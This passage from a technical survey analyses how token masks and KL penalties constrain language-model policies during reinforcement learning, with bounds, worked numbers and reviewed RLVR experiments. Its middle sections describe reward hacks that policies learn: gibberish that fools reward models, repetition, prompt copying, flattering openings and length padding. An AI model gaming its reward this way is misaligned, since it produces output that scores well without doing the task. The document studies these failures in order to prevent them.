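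A frozen mask with a probability threshold, like one of those in TrufLL, sets the clearest limit. Suppose the frozen model $\pi_0$ allows only tokens to which it gives a probability of at least $\alpha$. Any policy $\mu$ that samples only from those tokens satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_{v \in S} \mu(v) \log \frac{1}{\pi_0(v)} - H(\mu) \le \log \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

The inequality holds because each term $\log(1/\pi_0(v))$ is at most $\log(1/\alpha)$ and entropy is never negative. At $\alpha = 0.05$ the limit is 3.0 nats per token. A policy reaches this limit only if it always chooses a token whose probability under the frozen model is exactly 0.05.

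Divergence adds up across tokens, so a 100-token response can diverge from the frozen model by 300 nats, far above the maximum of 10 that Hugging Face recommends. The frozen model would give such a response a probability of about $10^{-130}$. The mask therefore rules out very unlikely tokens but leaves the response as a whole almost unconstrained. The limit on divergence also applies only while the mask is on.

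Other rules give weaker limits or none:

| Rule, applied to the frozen model | Lowest probability it keeps | Limit per token |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold, α = 0.05 | 0.05 | 3.0 nats |
| Min-p, fraction 0.05, top token at 0.5 | 0.025 | 3.7 nats |
| Min-p, fraction 0.05, top token at 0.01 | 0.0005 | 7.6 nats |
| Min-p, fraction e⁻¹³, top token at 0.5 | 0.0000011 | 13.7 nats |
| Top-p, top-k or a grammar | No fixed floor | None |

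Top-p sets no minimum probability for individual tokens because its cutoff depends on their total probability. Suppose the frozen model gives one token a probability of 0.89 and splits the other 0.11 evenly among 10,000 tokens. Top-p at 0.9 has to keep about 910 of those, each with a probability of 0.000011. A policy that learns to choose one of them every time diverges from the frozen model by 11.4 nats at that position. Top-p keeps the masked sampler close to the frozen model at the start of training, but it doesn't limit how far the policy can diverge as training continues.

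If the mask comes from a copy of the policy, each refresh changes the model from which the limit is measured. With a threshold of 0.05, the rollouts stay within 3.0 nats per token of the latest copy, but the copy can move away from the starting model. Suppose a token begins with a probability of 0.0001, and training at other positions gradually raises it to 0.06. The next refresh admits the token, and rewards can then raise its probability almost to 1. The policy is now about 9.2 nats from the starting model at that position, three times the frozen mask's limit. NLPO uses top-p, so it doesn't strictly limit movement even between refreshes.

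### Which hacks a mask excludes

A token mask can block a hack only if the hack needs a forbidden token. Masking works best against gibberish that fools a neural reward model. A fluent frozen model assigns very low probability to most of the tokens in such a string, so a threshold of 0.05 would usually block it within the first few tokens.

A looser mask may be enough to keep stray tokens out. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes top-p sampling at 0.99 during reinforcement learning and distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities. In distillation, the aim was to reduce problematic sequences that begin when the model samples an improbable token. But a top-p mask depends on the policy's own probabilities, so it blocks gibberish only while the policy considers gibberish improbable.

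Many hacks consist of likely tokens, which a mask leaves available. A phrase usually becomes more probable each time the model repeats it, so a mask allows repetition more readily the longer it continues. Copying the prompt is also easy, because its words are often among the likeliest next tokens. Replies often open with a compliment, and a reward model trained on human preferences may favor one. On IMDB, both PPO and NLPO learned to write fluent praise when trained without a KL penalty.

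A policy can also learn to write longer texts without using any token that the mask removes. Suppose the frozen model gives the end-of-text marker a probability of 0.5 after each complete sentence. A policy that always continues, for 50 more sentences, diverges from the frozen model by only 0.69 nats at each of those points, or 35 nats in total. A threshold can itself make texts longer, because it removes the end marker wherever the marker's probability is below $\alpha$.

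Masks miss these hacks because they check each token separately. If the frozen model gives each of twenty consecutive tokens a probability of 0.05, they all pass a threshold of 0.05, even though the model would produce that exact sequence only about once in $10^{26}$ attempts.

### Masks compared with the KL penalty

A KL penalty makes unlikely tokens costly but doesn't forbid them. For a single decision, the policy that maximizes the reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence is

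$$\pi^*(v) \propto \pi_0(v)\, e^{r(v)/\beta}$$

Suppose the policy chooses between an honest token and a hack that earns 1 more reward. The table shows how often the best policy under each restriction chooses the hack.

| Restriction | Hack starts at probability 0.000001 | Hack starts at probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Mask, α = 0.05 | 0 | 100% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.5 | 0.0007% | 45% |
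| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 2.2% | 99.96% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.05 | 99.8% | Over 99.99% |
| Mask and KL penalty, β = 0.5 | 0 | 45% |

The mask blocks the unlikely hack no matter how large its reward is, whereas a large enough reward overcomes any penalty. The mask has no effect on the likely hack, but a strong penalty reduces it by more than half.

The penalty is also summed over the whole response. At $\beta = 0.1$, an extra reward of 1 offsets 10 nats in total, which is enough for about three tokens with a starting probability of 0.05, or one with a probability of 0.000045. The penalty for the 50 extra sentences would be 3.5, so padding helps only if it raises the reward by more than that. The penalty for a flattering opening with a starting probability of 0.1 is just 0.23. Neither a mask nor a moderate penalty is likely to stop a hack that is penalized so little, so an engineer has to fix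 the reward function.

The case for using both a mask and a penalty is that the mask sets an absolute limit on how unlikely each token can be, while the penalty discourages large departures that build up over many permitted tokens. A mask can also work where a penalty fails completely, as in TrufLL, which trained a policy from random weights.

An engineer who combines them should compute the penalty over the full vocabulary, including the excluded tokens. The *Beam Model Technical Report* does this in distillation. Its rollouts use top-p sampling, but its loss compares the student with the teacher over every token in the vocabulary. Truncating the teacher as well could make the divergence infinite, because the teacher might then give zero probability to a token that the student can still sample.

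### Tokens that the sampler never tries

Suppose the only workable approach to a problem begins with a token of probability 0.01, and the model writes 64 rollouts. With the full vocabulary, the token appears 0.64 times on average, and the chance of seeing it at least once is

$$1 - 0.99^{64} = 0.47$$

If a mask excludes a token, the chance of sampling it at least once is zero, however many rollouts the model generates. If the mask keeps the token and the kept tokens have a total probability of 0.95, rescaling raises that chance slightly, to 49 per cent.

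A rollout that samples the token earns a reward only if the rest of the answer is also right. If 30 per cent of the continuations succeed, the chance that at least one of the 64 rollouts samples the token and earns a reward is 17 per cent. If the solution needs two such tokens, the chance that any of the 64 rollouts samples both is below 1 per cent. Rare solutions therefore remain unlikely even when sampling from the full vocabulary makes them possible.

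The harm a mask does therefore depends on what unrestricted sampling would have found. In the next table, the most likely token has a probability of 0.5.

| Token's probability | Chance of appearing in 64 unrestricted rollouts | Min-p, fraction 0.05 | Min-p, fraction e⁻¹³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.9% | Kept | Kept |
| 0.01 | 47% | Excluded | Kept |
| 0.001 | 6.2% | Excluded | Kept |
| 0.000001 | 0.006% | Excluded | Excluded |

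Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning's threshold of $e^{-13}$ barely reduces exploration here, since training would rarely have sampled the excluded token anyway. An ordinary min-p setting excludes a token that training would probably have sampled within two or three batches of this size.

A token with a low probability can still be a good choice. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) studies the first token of each response. In one example, "Convert" and "Initially", which ranked 19th and 20th, led to the same correct answer as the two most likely first tokens. Always starting with the 20th-ranked token gave more varied responses than ordinary sampling did, and choosing evenly among the top 20 gave the most variety. Sampling from a restricted vocabulary can therefore explore more widely than ordinary sampling if it spreads its choices more evenly within the set.

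Ordinary truncation does the opposite, because it rescales the policy's probabilities for the remaining tokens without changing their ratios. The same experiments found that the most likely first token became steadily more probable during training, even though the first token was only weakly related to correctness. Once that token's probability exceeds $p$, top-p removes every other first token. TrufLL's repetitive CLEVR questions may also result from its tight mask.

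### How an excluded token can regain probability

Training at other positions can raise an excluded token's probability through shared weights, as in the NLPO example. An update at the token's own position can also raise it, because changing one logit changes every probability. *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that reinforcing a successful but unlikely token can also raise the probabilities of other unlikely tokens.

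If a full-vocabulary learner takes a small step on token $a$ with advantage $A$, the log-probability of any other token $v$ changes by

$$\eta A \Big( \sum_u \pi(u)^2 - \pi(a) - \pi(v) \Big)$$

Suppose four tokens have probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, whose squares sum to 0.365. Top-p sampling at 0.9 excludes the fourth token, and the third receives an advantage of 1. The fourth token's log-probability then rises by $0.165\eta$, because the update takes probability mainly from the most likely token. With a renormalized learner, it rises by $0.232\eta$. If the first token had received the advantage instead, the fourth would have become less probable with either learner.

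A frozen mask continues to exclude the fourth token even as its probability rises. A top-p mask computed from the current policy includes the token once it becomes more likely than the third or its probability exceeds 0.10.

The rise is also no evidence of the token's quality, because no rollout has tested it at that position. In the runs where entropy exploded, an uncorrected learner moved probability to excluded tokens in general, and accuracy collapsed. An engineer who wants to test excluded tokens could turn the mask off for a small share of rollouts and use full-vocabulary log-probabilities for them.

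### Experiments on rare tokens

Researchers have studied rare tokens most closely in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks each answer. Huang, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested truncation most directly in *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO and applied top-p sampling to the rollouts. Even a top-p of 0.95 lowered performance substantially, and stricter settings lowered it further. They conclude that training needs low-probability tokens to improve reasoning.

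The experiment by Huang and colleagues doesn't establish that lost exploration caused the damage, because truncation also biases the update. They describe no correction in the learner, and their recipe takes 16 gradient steps on each batch and penalizes over-length responses. Both features made uncorrected truncation more harmful in Wang and colleagues' experiments, where renormalizing the learner's probabilities brought accuracy close to that of full-vocabulary training. Bias could therefore explain much of the damage that Huang and colleagues saw. Wang and colleagues' runs lasted at most 100 steps, however, so they don't rule out a slower loss of exploration.

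Rare tokens also have large effects on the update. For a sampled token with probability $\pi$, the absolute changes to the logits sum to $2\eta|A|(1-\pi)$, which is 99 times as large at a probability of 0.01 as at 0.99. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) examines the consequences on logic puzzles. Updating only on tokens with probabilities below 0.25 changed the likeliest tokens' probabilities more than updating on those likely tokens did. After an ordinary update, slightly fewer than half of the tokens with a positive advantage and a probability above 0.75 became more probable, although all of them should have.

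Yang and colleagues kept rare tokens in the rollouts but reduced their influence. One method multiplies each advantage by $\alpha\pi + 1 - \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is now a weighting constant. The other updates the model on the unlikely tokens first and then on the likely ones. On a three-billion-parameter model, the first method improved on GRPO's puzzle results by 35.9 per cent, the second by 38.5 per cent, and the two together by 46.2 per cent.

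The size of a single update overstates the role of tokens in the extreme tail, because the model rarely samples them. Averaged over draws, a token with probability $\pi$ contributes in proportion to $\pi(1-\pi)$. This value is the same for probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99, and about ten thousand times smaller for 0.000001. Updates therefore come mostly from tokens that ordinary sampling produces fairly often, and a mask strict enough to remove those tokens would also remove plausible choices.

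Huang and colleagues tried the opposite of Yang and colleagues' weighting, multiplying each advantage by $1 + \alpha(1-\pi)$ to give rare tokens more influence. They compared both methods on three sets of competition math problems. Pass@16 is the chance that at least one of 16 answers is right.

| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average accuracy | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 42.12% | 57.86% |
| DAPO, rare tokens given less weight | 43.11% | 53.63% |
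| DAPO, rare tokens given more weight | 43.75% | 62.33% |

The differences in accuracy are too small to show which method is better. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, trained the same model three times with the DAPO recipe and report an average accuracy of 42.48 per cent with a spread of 1.35 points, about as large as the biggest accuracy gap between the methods here. The pass@16 gap of 8.7 points is more convincing evidence that rare tokens preserve variety. But the run that gave rare tokens less weight also used a tighter upper clipping limit, which lowers entropy and may explain part of the pass@16 gap.

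*Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* describes Lp-Reg, a method that uses a mask to protect rare tokens rather than remove them from rollouts. The model samples freely, then a min-p filter drops every token whose probability is below 2 per cent of the top token's and rescales the rest to form a target distribution. The loss pulls the policy toward this target only where the sampled token passed the filter, had a negative advantage and was among the least likely 1 per cent of tokens in the batch.

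With the target held fixed, Lp-Reg pushes the logits in proportion to $\mu - \pi$, the target's probabilities minus the policy's. Uncorrected truncation causes drift in the same direction when advantages are positive. Lp-Reg applies this push by design, and only where a negative advantage would make a plausible rare token less likely.

Training collapsed without the filter. GRPO averaged 57.43 per cent accuracy with 14 billion parameters and 48.56 per cent with 32 billion. Adding a general entropy bonus lowered these scores to 50.40 and 23.32 per cent, while Lp-Reg scored 60.17 and 52.54 per cent. These are each method's best scores during training, which favors methods whose scores fluctuate. When Lp-Reg took several gradient steps per batch, it scored 57.08 per cent with 14 billion parameters, slightly below the 57.29 per cent of KL-Cov, another method of controlling entropy.

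The two views of rare tokens are compatible if they concern different tokens. *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* (2026) reviews earlier work that traces instability to improbable tokens at positions where the model is otherwise confident. Min-p targets those tokens because its threshold rises with the probability of the most likely token. A token with probability 0.01 is more suspect when another token has probability 0.97 than when it is one of a hundred equally likely tokens.

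Sampling bad tokens can be useful too, because it lets the model learn to avoid them. *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* finds that negative advantages on unlikely tokens reduce entropy, and that restricting those updates raises entropy and causes collapse. A truncated sampler provides no such updates for the tokens it excludes.

### Whether training goes beyond the starting model

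If reinforcement learning mostly makes existing solutions more reliable, a mask derived from the starting model should do less harm than if training discovers new ones. An unmasked softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so the model can in principle sample any solution, and what matters in practice is which ones it finds in a limited number of attempts.

*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared trained models with their starting models on the same questions, with up to 16,384 attempts per question. ProRL-1.5B-v2, a reasoning model trained for an unusually long time, could still solve 2,388 of the questions that its starting model could solve. It lost the ability to solve 175 others and gained the ability to solve 48 new ones. If gains and losses had been equally likely, this split would be more than eight standard deviations from an even one.

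Losses exceeded gains in all eight models, but the difference for OLMo-2-0425-1B, with 104 losses and 83 gains, could be chance. Training also made many solutions far easier to find. On a hard graph-coloring task, first-attempt accuracy rose from 12 per cent for the starting model to 96 per cent for an earlier ProRL version, though both solved every problem within 2,048 attempts. On a few other tasks, the ProRL version stayed ahead at every number of attempts tested, so training can sometimes extend what a model solves in practice.

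*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines a shorter run on grade-school mathematics. After training, the model solved 29 problems that the starting model had failed when it always chose the most likely token. With sampling, the starting model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. The paper concludes that short training mainly brings out abilities the model already has, while longer training can modestly improve reasoning.

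These results don't show that a masked model would find the same solutions. Even if the starting model succeeds once in 64 attempts, the successful response may contain a token that a mask would exclude. *Sparse but Critical* is more relevant to masks because it compares models token by token. Meng and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with two models trained from it, one with DAPO and one with SimpleRL, a more conservative recipe. At least 83 per cent of positions had almost unchanged distributions after DAPO, and 98 per cent after SimpleRL. Where the distributions clearly differed, the trained model's top choice was among the starting model's top three more than 80 per cent of the time for DAPO and 90 per cent for SimpleRL.

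At those positions, only about 5 per cent of the DAPO model's top choices had a starting probability below 0.01, and almost none of SimpleRL's did. A frozen mask with $\alpha = 0.01$ would therefore have allowed nearly all of these choices, while one with $\alpha = 0.05$ would have blocked more.

A small share of tokens can still affect accuracy. When Meng and colleagues had the starting model write each response except for about 280 tokens, which came from the DAPO model, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 8 to over 44 per cent. If 5 per cent of those tokens had a probability below 0.01 under the starting model, a mask at that threshold would have blocked about 14 in each response. Meng and colleagues suggest that promoting such unlikely tokens may be important, because the stronger DAPO model does it more often. They chose which tokens to swap by how much the two models' distributions differed,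 so the experiment doesn't isolate what the least likely tokens contributed.
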